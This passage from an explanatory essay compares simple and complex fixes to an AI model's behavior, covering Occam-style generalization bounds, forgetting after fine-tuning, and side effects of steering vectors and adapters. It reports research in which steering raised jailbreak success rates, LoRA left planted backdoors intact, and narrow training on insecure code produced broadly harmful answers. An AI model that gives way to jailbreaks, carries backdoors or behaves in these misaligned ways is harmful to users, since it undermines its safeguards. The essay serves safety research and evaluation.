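| Best of a dozen listed in advance | 12 | 0.052 |
| Best of 500 listed in advance | 500 | 0.068 |
| Any version reachable in twelve rounds of better-or-worse feedback | 4,095 | 0.075 |
| Any 680-bit instruction | 2<sup>680</sup> | 0.49 |
| Any 65,536-bit steering vector | 2<sup>65,536</sup> | 4.8 (empty) |

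An engineer who reads the failed test conversations and rewrites the fix to deal with them gets far more than one bit of feedback per round, and soon nobody can say how many versions were possible. Description length then becomes useful again, because fix A is one of at most 2<sup>680</sup> instructions however the engineer arrived at it, and this limits the gap to at most 0.49. Description length gives no useful limit for a steering vector, so without a record of how the vector was developed, the company needs new conversations to find out how good it is.

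Domingos drew a similar lesson. In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, he calculates the expected error of a rule from the search steps that led to it, and reports that two versions of this method made a rule-learning program significantly more accurate. The same rule therefore has a different expected error depending on how somebody found it, which he admits sounds paradoxical. If one engineer wrote fix A at the first attempt and another arrived at the same forty tokens after 500 attempts on the test, the two instructions will behave identically. But the company has more reason to trust the 4% score in the first case.

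Engineers can't improve the guarantee by reducing the number of candidates after the test. Once fix B has won, its engineer could claim that it was the only candidate, and the formula would give a gap of 0.039. Sterkenburg discusses a version of this trick in a 2025 sequel, also called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, and explains why it fails. The guarantees are statements about what will probably happen when the sample is drawn, and they depend on candidates chosen before then.

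### Guarantees for real prompts and adapters

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) calculated such bounds for actual prompts in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*. They worked with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To classify images with CLIP, a person writes a description of each class, and the software picks the description that best fits each image. The researchers used prompts written by people and prompts found by a search that could try each of 49,408 tokens at every position.

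They compared a plain code, which uses the same number of bits for every token, with a code based on a language model's probabilities. Each code gives a guaranteed upper limit on the error rate for new images, called a PAC-Bayes bound. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, prompts written by people had an error rate of 24.3% on the training images and 25.6% on new ones. The bound was 44.8% with the plain code and 31.9% with the language model's code. An earlier bound for a network's trained weights, also calculated without setting any data aside, was 93%.

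Fix A would also benefit from the same change of code. If a language model can encode the fix's forty tokens in 160 bits instead of 680, the gap on 10,000 development conversations falls from 0.15 to about 0.075.

Akinwande and colleagues also tried to make their search overfit by replacing some of the correct labels in the training data with random ones. Ordinary neural networks can memorize random labels, but the prompts couldn't. The prompts' accuracy fell on both the training data and new data, as one would expect of a fix with too little capacity to store noise.

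But in one case from the same experiments, the less simple method clearly did better. With only 20 training images for each of ten classes, the search found prompts that misclassified 4 of the 200 training images (2%). A linear probe, a small classifier trained on CLIP's internal representation of the images, misclassified none. The second razor would favor the prompts in such a near-tie, and so would the bounds, which guaranteed an error rate of at most 63% for the prompts but gave no guarantee for the probe. On new images, the prompts were wrong 13.8% of the time and the probe 3.8%. With 100 classes, the probe again had the lower error rate on new images, 19.8% compared with 36.7%, though it had also been well ahead on the training images.

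The evidence from language models is thinner. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used software to write hate speech detection prompts for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with only 150 to 300 labeled comments. When the software optimized only for accuracy, it produced a long question about hatred or prejudice toward groups, with a list of characteristics and a clause about intent. The long prompt's error rate was 8.7% on the comments used for the search and 14.1% on new ones. When the software instead minimized a bound that penalizes improbable wording, it produced "Is this hate speech?" The short prompt's error rate was higher on the comments used for the search, at 13.1%, but lower on new ones, at 11.2%.

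This result fits the second razor, but it comes from a single task, and the confidence intervals for all the prompts' error rates on new comments overlap. The guarantee for the short prompt was also weak, at 46.8%, though still much better than the one for the long prompt, which was empty.

A trained fix can have a shorter description than an instruction. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained to improve a model's math take 208 bits, less than a third of fix A's 680. With their 7,500 training problems and δ = 0.05, the Occam bound limits the gap to about 0.10, compared with 0.18 for a 680-bit instruction developed on the same problems. This assumes that the base model had not already learned from those problems. The bound therefore gives no general reason to prefer prompting to training.

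### Simple fixes or few fixes

The Occam bound depends on the number of hypotheses in a set, so it may have nothing to do with simplicity. In *Learning From Data*, a lecture course at Caltech, Abu-Mostafa explains that people usually call an individual hypothesis simple, while the proofs are about the simplicity of a whole set.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl noticed this in 1978, in one of the earliest papers on the subject. After deriving results like the Occam bound, he added that the role of simplicity in them was "only incidental". Sterkenburg quotes him as saying that any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results, which means that short descriptions help only because there are few of them.

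*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), a note by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, uses a deliberately absurd example to show that long rules can have the same guarantee as short ones. Shalizi lists all possible classification rules in some order and considers only those whose position is *m*<sup>*m*<sup>*m*</sup></sup> for one of the 168 prime numbers *m* up to 1,000. Most of these positions are so far down the list that the rules must be extremely long. Yet if one of the 168 rules classifies 1,000 random cases perfectly, a developer can be more than 99% confident that its true error rate is below 1%, because 168 × 0.99<sup>1000</sup> is about 0.007. Similarly, a company could write 500 ten-page policy documents, fix them before the test and then use the one that scored best, and its guarantee would be as good as if it had written 500 short sentences.

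In 2020, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann extended this argument by describing an "anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses in a class. He argued that it needs no more data than an algorithm that considers the same number of simple ones. Either algorithm will fail if none of its hypotheses is close to the truth. Herrmann argued that we can expect the Occam version to avoid this only by tacitly assuming that the hypotheses in the class are similar enough that even a small selection will contain one that fits. On that assumption, a selection of complex hypotheses would work as well.

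Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the anti-Occam algorithm is often impossible to define. Descriptions can usually be made longer without limit, so there may be no most complex hypotheses to start from. But there is always a shortest description, and someone who starts there and keeps raising the permitted length will eventually reach the right one without knowing anything about it in advance. A search through Shalizi's prime-numbered rules would succeed only if the searcher already knew that a good rule was among them. Shalizi has since responded that Herrmann's algorithm seems well defined to him but depends on the choice of language, and that the same is true of the original Occam algorithms.

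Despite this disagreement, Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept Herrmann's main conclusion, that these algorithms don't make simple hypotheses more credible. They defend a way to organize a search. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of fix will work can sensibly try one-sentence instructions first, then longer ones, then adapters. That is good advice about what to build, but it doesn't help the company choose between A and B once both exist and have the same score.

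Sterkenburg defends more of the razor than this, though he applies it to classes of hypotheses rather than to individual ones. In the earlier paper, he counts a class as simple if it has a low VC dimension, which means it can fit few different patterns of data. He argues that being reasonably sure of finding nearly the best hypothesis in a class requires a finite VC dimension, and that a lower one gives a stronger guarantee from the same amount of data. This is a reason to search a simple class when possible, but the guarantee is relative to the class. If no forty-token instruction can stop the assistant from giving in, a careful search through all of them will find only the best of the instructions that fail, so what the engineer already knows about the problem limits how simple the class should be.

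A tie removes some of that worry, because the simple class has produced a fix that scores as well as anything from the complex one. Sterkenburg's sequel defends structural risk minimization, which chooses the hypothesis with the lowest sum of observed error and a penalty for the capacity of its class. If two fixes have the same observed error on the data used to develop them, this method picks the one from the simpler class.

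Sterkenburg argues that preferring simplicity is sensible even for someone who has no opinion on whether the world is simple. In one of his examples, a developer sorts a large class of hypotheses into 100 nested levels of increasing capacity. If there is a good hypothesis at level 25, the error margin is about half what it would be without the sorting. If the only good ones are at level 100, the margin is just a few percent wider. A preference for simplicity can therefore narrow the margin a lot, at the risk of widening it slightly. But this argument applies to searching for a hypothesis. Like the Occam bound, it has no bearing on comparing two finished fixes on a fresh test.

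### The Akaike and Bayesian arguments

Two other arguments for simplicity come from statistics. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober based one on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. Adjusting a model's parameters to fit a set of data also fits some of the noise, so the model's fit to that data overstates how well it will predict new data. Akaike showed that the overstatement is on average about one unit of log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data) per adjustable parameter. So if two models fit the data equally well, the one with fewer parameters should predict new data better.

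The result assumes that the new data come from the same source, that the model is at least close to the process that produced the data, and that the sample is large compared with the number of parameters. The last assumption fails for fix B, whose adapter alone has three million parameters and was fitted to 10,000 conversations in this example. There is also no obvious way to count the adjustable parameters of an English sentence. Even if the assumptions held, the argument would not apply to a fresh test, because nobody has adjusted any parameters to fit that test. According to Sterkenburg's sequel, most philosophers now think we can draw only limited lessons from such statistical methods about simplicity in science generally.

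The physicist David MacKay popularized a Bayesian argument for Occam's razor in the early 1990s. A flexible theory has to spread its probability over many possible results, so each one gets less. Suppose one theory of how a fix works predicts between 30 and 49 failures, and a more flexible theory predicts between 0 and 999, with every number in each range equally likely. A result of 40 failures has a probability of 1 in 20 under the first theory and 1 in 1,000 under the second. If the two theories were equally plausible beforehand, observing 40 failures makes the first 50 times as probable as the second.

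The argument is attractive because it works without anyone having to penalize the flexible theory. It does require both theories to assign definite probabilities to results, and changing those probabilities can change the conclusion. The argument also compares explanations of data, and a fix isn't an explanation. The company wants to know how often each fix fails. If it has the same expectations about the failure rates of A and B before the test, then 40 failures in 1,000 lead to the same estimate for both, however long their descriptions are.

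The company could start out expecting less of complicated fixes, but it would need a reason. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, surveys the textbook defenses of Occam's razor and finds them all "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". A Bayesian who assumes that simple fixes are better and then concludes that fix A is better is reasoning in a circle.

Records of earlier fixes would be a better reason. Suppose the company finds that its past instructions later failed in about 3% of new conversations and its past pipelines in 8%, and it gives each record as much weight as 500 test conversations. Its estimated failure rate becomes (15 + 40)/1,500, or 3.7%, for fix A and (40 + 40)/1,500, or 5.3%, for fix B. The company's experience with the two kinds of fix breaks the tie in favor of the simpler one, but it could just as easily have favored pipelines.

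## Whether a smaller change has fewer side effects

Either fix could score 4% on the company's test and still make the assistant worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with something dangerous. Many engineers would expect fix A to have fewer of these side effects because it changes the model less and so should preserve more of what already worked.

That argument assumes that a small change in behavior does little damage, and that a fix that looks small changes behavior only a little. Pinsker's inequality partly supports the first assumption. If the KL divergence between the model with the fix and the base model is *D* nats on some set of prompts, the probability of any given kind of reply to those prompts changes by at most √(*D*/2). For example, a fix with a divergence of 0.02 nats on medical questions can't raise the rate of dangerous answers to them by more than 10 percentage points,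 however simple or complex the fix is.

The guarantee covers only the prompts on which someone measured the divergence, and people use a general assistant for more things than a developer can list. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore asked whether divergence on the training prompts predicts damage on other prompts.

### Same score, different losses

The researchers taught models new tasks with the two usual kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers collected in advance, while reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained the three-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on math, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They added no penalty for moving away from the original model.

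After training, the researchers tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, truthfulness and programming, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. A drop in such skills is called catastrophic forgetting. With either method, a model can learn more of the new task but forget more of its old skills, depending on settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). So the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting. When the new task was math, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in other skills.

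To look for the cause, they built a toy version with a small network that recognizes clothing and tells even handwritten digits from odd ones. For each handwritten digit, the network outputs a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so it can label a 4 as "4", "0" or "8". Many different sets of answers therefore get a perfect score. The researchers trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

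The KL divergence on the digit images accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever training method the researchers used. The size of the change in the weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it, and the size of the change in the activations accounted for 52% to 55%. The rank of the weight changes did not help explain forgetting, since every method produced changes of full rank. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation, but the researchers compared it with the other measures only on the toy task.

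To test the idea directly, they also calculated the correct answers for each digit image that were closest to what the network already gave, and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore seems to depend on the model that training produces, and methods other than reinforcement learning can produce such a model too.

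The running example shows why reinforcement learning tends to end up close to the original model. The unmodified assistant resists false claims in 70% of test conversations. Suppose training removes the replies that give in and divides the probability of each remaining reply by 0.7. The assistant then never gives in, and its reverse KL divergence from the original is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36 nats, which is the smallest possible for an assistant that never gives in. Now suppose the assistant instead learns to answer every false claim with one stock sentence that it used to produce once in 1,000 replies. It also never gives in, but its reverse divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

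Reinforcement learning works by making the model's own successful replies more likely, so it drifts toward the nearby solution. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward whatever answers someone has supplied, which may be far away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the nearest solution under certain conditions, though they acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet them. The proof also concerns reverse KL divergence, while the best predictor of forgetting in their experiments was the forward version. (The reverse version was close behind on the toy task, at 93%.)

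### How far KL divergence predicts forgetting

*Retaining by Doing*, a study from about the same time, also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. It used Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. In one comparison, the two methods improved Qwen2.5-7B's score on general-knowledge questions by similar amounts, 9.4 points for supervised fine-tuning and 8.4 for reinforcement learning. The model's average score on other tasks, including two safety tests, fell by 14.6 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 0.2 after reinforcement learning.

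Both papers identify on-policy data, meaning answers that the model itself produces during training, as the decisive factor. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the model also learned from its wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* found that an explicit penalty on KL divergence was mostly unnecessary, and that supervised fine-tuning caused little forgetting if the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) groups both papers under "implicit regularization", which means that the training method itself keeps the model near its starting point.

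They disagree about whether KL divergence explains the result. In *Retaining by Doing*, reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergences and the smallest losses on other tasks, but the pattern did not hold between two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on the knowledge questions with another model's answers, the divergence was 48.4 and the loss was 28.9 points. With correct answers that Llama itself had written before training, the divergence fell to 39.3 but the loss rose to 34.6 points. A small Qwen model showed the same reversal. The estimates used only 100 examples each, so some of this may be noise. Still, the overall correlation of 0.52 means a straight line through these results accounts for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

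Those runs also don't fit the theory well. A model's own correct answers are the nearby target that the proof describes, yet training on a batch collected at the start moved the model far from where it began. The researchers collected only five answers per question, and the model may have learned those particular answers too well. Lower learning rates reduced the forgetting but kept the model from reaching the target score.

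Other results are also mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link between KL divergence and forgetting after training on one dataset and often a negative link after training on another, with only six models in each comparison. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models' safety and helpfulness scores both fell as fine-tuning moved them further from the base model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left more of a Qwen model's existing circuits intact, but the model trained this way also learned the new task more slowly, so the methods did not perform equally well.

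Experiments that deliberately limit the divergence are more persuasive than correlations. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on old data, which prevented forgetting better than training on that data again. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), combining the two methods removed nearly all forgetting in models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights, though the models learned the new task slightly less well. Both penalties apply to prompts chosen to represent what the developer wants to keep, where Pinsker's inequality already guarantees protection. There is weaker support for the bolder idea that damage can be predicted from the new task alone, which Shenfeld and colleagues tested only on ways of training a model. It may not hold for an instruction like fix A or a filter like the one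 in fix B.

### Few numbers, large side effects

The other assumption, that a fix which looks small changes behavior only a little, is weaker. For example, Shapira and colleagues' thirty-word instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's exam accuracy by 21 points. A drop that large requires a KL divergence of at least 0.09 nats on the exam questions, about a quarter of the minimum that fixes A and B need on the conversations they are meant to change.

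Steering vectors are a harder test because they contain only a few thousand numbers and developers value them as lightweight and precise. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) used vectors to reduce over-refusal, which is when a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five ways of computing a vector on four models, with 256 training examples that included proper refusals of harmful requests so that steering would preserve those refusals.

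The researchers then ran checks that a careful developer might run, testing general knowledge, math, fluency and the handling of plainly harmful requests. Finally, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows results before and after steering with the method that subtracts one set of average activations from another.

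| Model | Harmless requests answered | Exam accuracy | Harmful requests handled safely | Handled safely despite a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

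The ordinary checks found a few problems, such as the eight-point drop in safe handling for Llama-3.2-3B, but most of the changes were not statistically significant. Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. The vector with the smallest drop also cut Qwen2.5-7B's exam accuracy from 62% to 33%.

A vector that makes Qwen2.5-7B more willing to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer harmful requests with a jailbreak attached. Goyal and Daumé III suggest this is because the two kinds of request produce similar activations in the model.

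Vectors can have this kind of side effect even when they aren't meant to weaken refusals. The vectors in this experiment were meant to weaken one kind of refusal, which may explain why they also weakened a neighboring kind. But *Steering Externalities* built vectors from harmless data to improve truthfulness, reasoning and the formatting of answers, and these also made jailbreaks more likely to work, with success rates above 80% on standard benchmarks.

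In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models of 3 to 32 billion weights toward traits with no explicit connection to refusal, such as openness, self-awareness and sycophancy. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50.

Direction explains much of that range, whereas the number of entries can't, because all vectors for the same layer of a model have the same number. In each model, the researchers found a "refusal direction" by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, then measured how closely each vector aligned with it. In five of the six models, this alignment accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how strongly the vectors affected jailbreaks, but in the smallest model it accounted for almost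 none.

Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction made jailbreaks easier, and steering toward sycophancy generally had this effect. A vector against sycophancy might therefore make the company's assistant refuse more often. One of the vectors aligned with refusal sharply increased refusals of harmless requests too. The company's test would not detect a change in either direction, because no user in it asks for anything dangerous.

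Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced the average effect on jailbreaks by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Li and Kasneci (August 2026) did much better in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* by using an algorithm to search for the harmful part of the vector. The algorithm looks for one direction whose removal restores refusals of harmful requests, while limiting how much the intended effect may change and how often the model may refuse harmless requests. The table gives the average success rate of harmful requests across three steered traits and seven test conditions, six of which used jailbreaks.

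| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the intended effect on average. The repair also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that the search had not used. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals rose at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

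A repaired vector has as many parameters as the original. It is more complicated to make, requiring three sets of prompts and an extra round of optimization, but it has fewer side effects. The optimization limits how much steering changes the model's probabilities for words such as "cannot" on harmful and harmless requests. It also limits how much the new vector's full output differs from the old vector's on prompts that call for the steered trait. When the researchers dropped the limits that guard against false refusals and preserve the intended effect, jailbreaks hardly ever succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

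A steering vector can also change the wrong outputs while the overall score improves. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues used steering to reduce social stereotypes. It suppressed stereotyped outputs in models that had only been pretrained, but in fine-tuned models, the kind that companies usually release, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. This difference was not visible in the aggregate scores. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning entangles unrelated behaviors inside the model. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* likewise found that behaviors such as refusal and sycophancy share internal representations, in models of up to 70 billion weights.

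Adding a component can make a fix's effect narrower. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) proposes classifying inputs first and steering only on those that look problematic. Similarly, Fix B rewrites only the replies its classifier flags. Fix A's instruction is present in every conversation, including unrelated ones about train times or recipes.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

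A low-rank adapter is small in a different way, because it can change every entry in a table of weights but only in a few coordinated patterns. If that kind of smallness limits side effects, an adapter should do less damage than full fine-tuning when both reach the same score on the new task.

Adapters often forget less than full fine-tuning, but the two methods often don't perform equally well. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on a series of tasks and measured how much accuracy it lost on the earlier ones. The average loss was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA adapters. Full fine-tuning still had higher final average accuracy, at 64.5% against 59.5%, because the adapters had learned less in the first place and so had less to forget.

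*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses a simplified mathematical model to describe when an adapter could match full fine-tuning on a new task while preserving performance on old ones. The new task must need only a few patterns of change, and the LLM's existing abilities must be spread over many patterns so that they can absorb the adapter's inevitable overshoot. If those abilities are concentrated in a few patterns, no adapter rank works well for both the new task and the old ones. An adapter's size does not show whether a real LLM meets these conditions.

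The two methods also change the weights differently. Any table of weights equals a sum of rank-1 patterns, each with its own direction and strength. Shuttleworth and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA creates what they called "intruder dimensions", strong new patterns whose directions are unlike any in the original table, while full fine-tuning creates none. Adjusting the strength of the intruders restored the model's earlier behavior, so they were causing some of the forgetting. *VeFA* (2025) found intruders in adapters for every language task it examined, and *Beyond LoRA* (2026) notes that models with more of them tend to do worse at what they learned in pretraining.

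*The Intruder Threshold* (2026), which builds on this work, predicts how strong an adapter's change to a layer can be before an intruder appears. In tests with changes of equal size, layers past the predicted threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. Capping the change to each layer cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model without lowering its score on the new task. As with steering vectors, the size of a change is a poor guide to its side effects unless one also knows where the change falls.

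Training settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey, reports that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, but is more sensitive to the learning rate. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six lightweight methods and found that LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, a high learning rate made it forget the most. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* found severe forgetting with standard LoRA training, which seemed to be worse in larger models. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models kept their old skills when the researchers combined LoRA with reinforcement learning and a large pretrained model, but forgot them when any one of the three was removed.

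Less forgetting also isn't always good for safety, because a fix that preserves what already worked will usually preserve existing faults too. For example, someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), full fine-tuning on a new task often erases backdoors, while LoRA often leaves them working.

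### Measuring change where it matters

A small KL divergence on a set of prompts limits side effects on those prompts, and a small divergence on the new task is a fair but unreliable sign of less forgetting elsewhere. Parameter count, the rank of the change and the size of the change in the weights are poor predictors of side effects. The company therefore has little reason to expect fewer side effects from fix A than from fix B just because A uses only 40 tokens. RL's razor favors the fix with the smaller KL divergence from the original assistant, which might be B.

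The company can find out with fairly little effort, because nobody has to grade the answers to measure divergence. For fix A, it can take replies from the unmodified assistant and compute how probable they are with and without the instruction. It can do the same for fix B's adapter. The rewriting step makes exact probabilities hard to compute, but the company can count how often the classifier flags a reply. If the classifier flags 1% of replies to ordinary questions, rewriting can't change the rate of any kind of reply to those questions by more than one percentage point.

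An average over everyday conversations can still hide a serious side effect. Steering cut Llama-3.1-8B's safe handling of jailbreaks from 55% to 27%, which implies a divergence of at least 0.17 nats on those prompts. If only one conversation in 1,000 contains a jailbreak, that drop might add as little as 0.00017 nats to the overall average, too little to notice. The company therefore has to measure divergence separately on rare prompts where a change would do harm, such as jailbreaks, requests for dangerous help, and conversations in which the user is right and the assistant is wrong.

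## Whether a simpler fix works in new situations

The company can measure how much fixes A and B change the assistant's behavior on any prompts it thinks of, but users will also send prompts it didn't anticipate. They may paste in invented studies, argue over fifty messages, or give the assistant a long task and leave it unsupervised. The Occam bound doesn't cover these situations, though one might still expect a 40-token instruction to work in them because it can store few quirks of a particular test.

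### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why a tie on an ordinary test is weak evidence about performance in new conditions. They call a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data. For example, they trained image classifiers repeatedly on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Accuracy hardly varied among the classifiers on ordinary new photographs, but it varied much more on pixelated ones. Networks that detect eye disease in retinal images showed a similar pattern when tested on images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

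All the classifiers in such a comparison have the same number of weights and the same training script. A developer who counted their components, parameters or steps would find them equally simple, even though some work better than others in new conditions.

Fixes A and B differ far more than two random seeds do, so their equal test scores are even weaker evidence that they will behave alike in new situations. An assistant that rechecks the disputed fact would do well on the company's test, and so would one that refuses to change its answer whenever a user sounds annoyed. The company would notice the difference only when an annoyed user turned out to be right.

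### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

Neural networks' built-in bias toward simple rules helps them with new cases of the same kind, but it does harm when a rule depends on a cue that later stops being reliable.

Early examples came from image recognition. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others. It often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues named such failures "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual tests but fails in harder conditions.

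Harshay Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 how strongly neural networks can prefer simple rules. They made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Every image in one class paired a 0 with a car, and every image in the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks learned to use only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the images, accuracy fell to about chance, although the vehicle still identified the class.

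A more worrying case in language models is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained models to write code with hidden security holes and the models began giving harmful answers to everyday questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2026 explanation by Soligo and colleagues, which is that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is more stable. Measured by the size of that change, general misalignment is simpler, but it is also more dangerous.

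Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, tries to keep a model from learning the wrong rule by adding a step to training. Researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts, such as crime or violence. They find candidates with either principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder. The first finds the directions along which activations vary most. The second is a separate network trained to break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person then inspects the candidates and picks the unwanted ones. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model while removing those directions from its activations, so that training can't use them.

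With the insecure-code data, this cut misalignment by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and by a factor of 6 in a Mistral model with 24 billion. Both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples did not have the same effect, and removing randomly chosen directions worked less well.

The method also worked on some shortcuts deliberately built into the training data. In one task, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but a stereotype about the person's profession gave the same answer in every training example. Another task showed two questions at once, and the model had to learn which one to ignore. When the test reversed the false cue, accuracy in some cases rose from nearly 0% with ordinary training to nearly 100% with the extra step. The method failed when the researchers could not separate the two concepts, such as when one question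 was about pronouns and the other about subject-verb agreement.

A fix can be short to describe without producing a simple rule inside the model. Fix B's adapter learned from examples and may have picked up a shortcut from them. Fix A has the advantage of stating the intended behavior in words, but the assistant still has to work out what those words require in an unfamiliar case, and that ability also comes from training. Shapira and colleagues' thirty-word instruction, for example, helped much less once users argued their point.

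### Five ways to contain bad training data

In a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Kaczér and colleagues compared five safeguards that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen models on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, then asked them unrelated general questions.

One safeguard penalizes KL divergence from the original model on the training data, and another penalizes changes in the model's activations. Two others push the model toward bad behavior only during training, so that the training itself shifts the model less in that direction. One of these adds a steering vector for "evil" to the activations, and the other uses the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant." The fifth mixes ordinary, harmless examples into the training data.

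The researchers also developed a more elaborate version of the fifth. They trained several misaligned models and scored each harmless example by how much lower its probability was under those models than under the original model. They then used the top-scoring examples, except for refusals, which made the trained model less coherent.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to general questions, averaged over the four kinds of harmful data. It also shows whether the safeguards interfered with two harmless tasks. The first was algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, with results averaged over three difficulty levels. The second was ordinary math, which a smaller Qwen model learned through reinforcement learning. That model scored 66% before training.

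| Safeguard | Misaligned answers | Swapped algebra | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 34.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.3% | 87.7% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 34.0% | not tested |
| "Evil" vector | 0.8% | 35.3% | 38.3% |
| "Evil" prompt | 11.5% | 35.6% | 91.0% |
| Ordinary examples, picked at random | 2.2% | 33.9% | 91.3% |
| Ordinary examples, picked by score | 1.0% | 35.7% | not tested |

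The two penalties are about equally simple, since each adds one term to the quantity that training minimizes, but one nearly eliminated the misalignment and the other did nothing. The six-word "evil" prompt prevented less than half of the misaligned answers in this model, though it worked better in one with 32 billion weights. The method that picks examples by score takes the most preparation, and Kaczér and colleagues judged it the best overall. It added only 5% to the training data. It also worked against the insecure code, even though the misaligned scoring models had learned from the other three subjects.

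The KL penalty failed at swapped algebra, which limits the case for staying close to the original model. If a task requires behavior that the original model would almost never produce, the penalty can prevent the model from learning it. This may be rare in practice. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model learned slightly more with the penalty than without it.

The "evil" vector and the examples picked by score were almost tied at preventing misaligned answers. But the vector ruined the math training, leaving the smaller model well below its starting score, while randomly picked examples did the math training no harm. A developer who had seen only the results on misaligned answers could not have predicted this from the size of either safeguard.

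### Anthropic's two sets of training data

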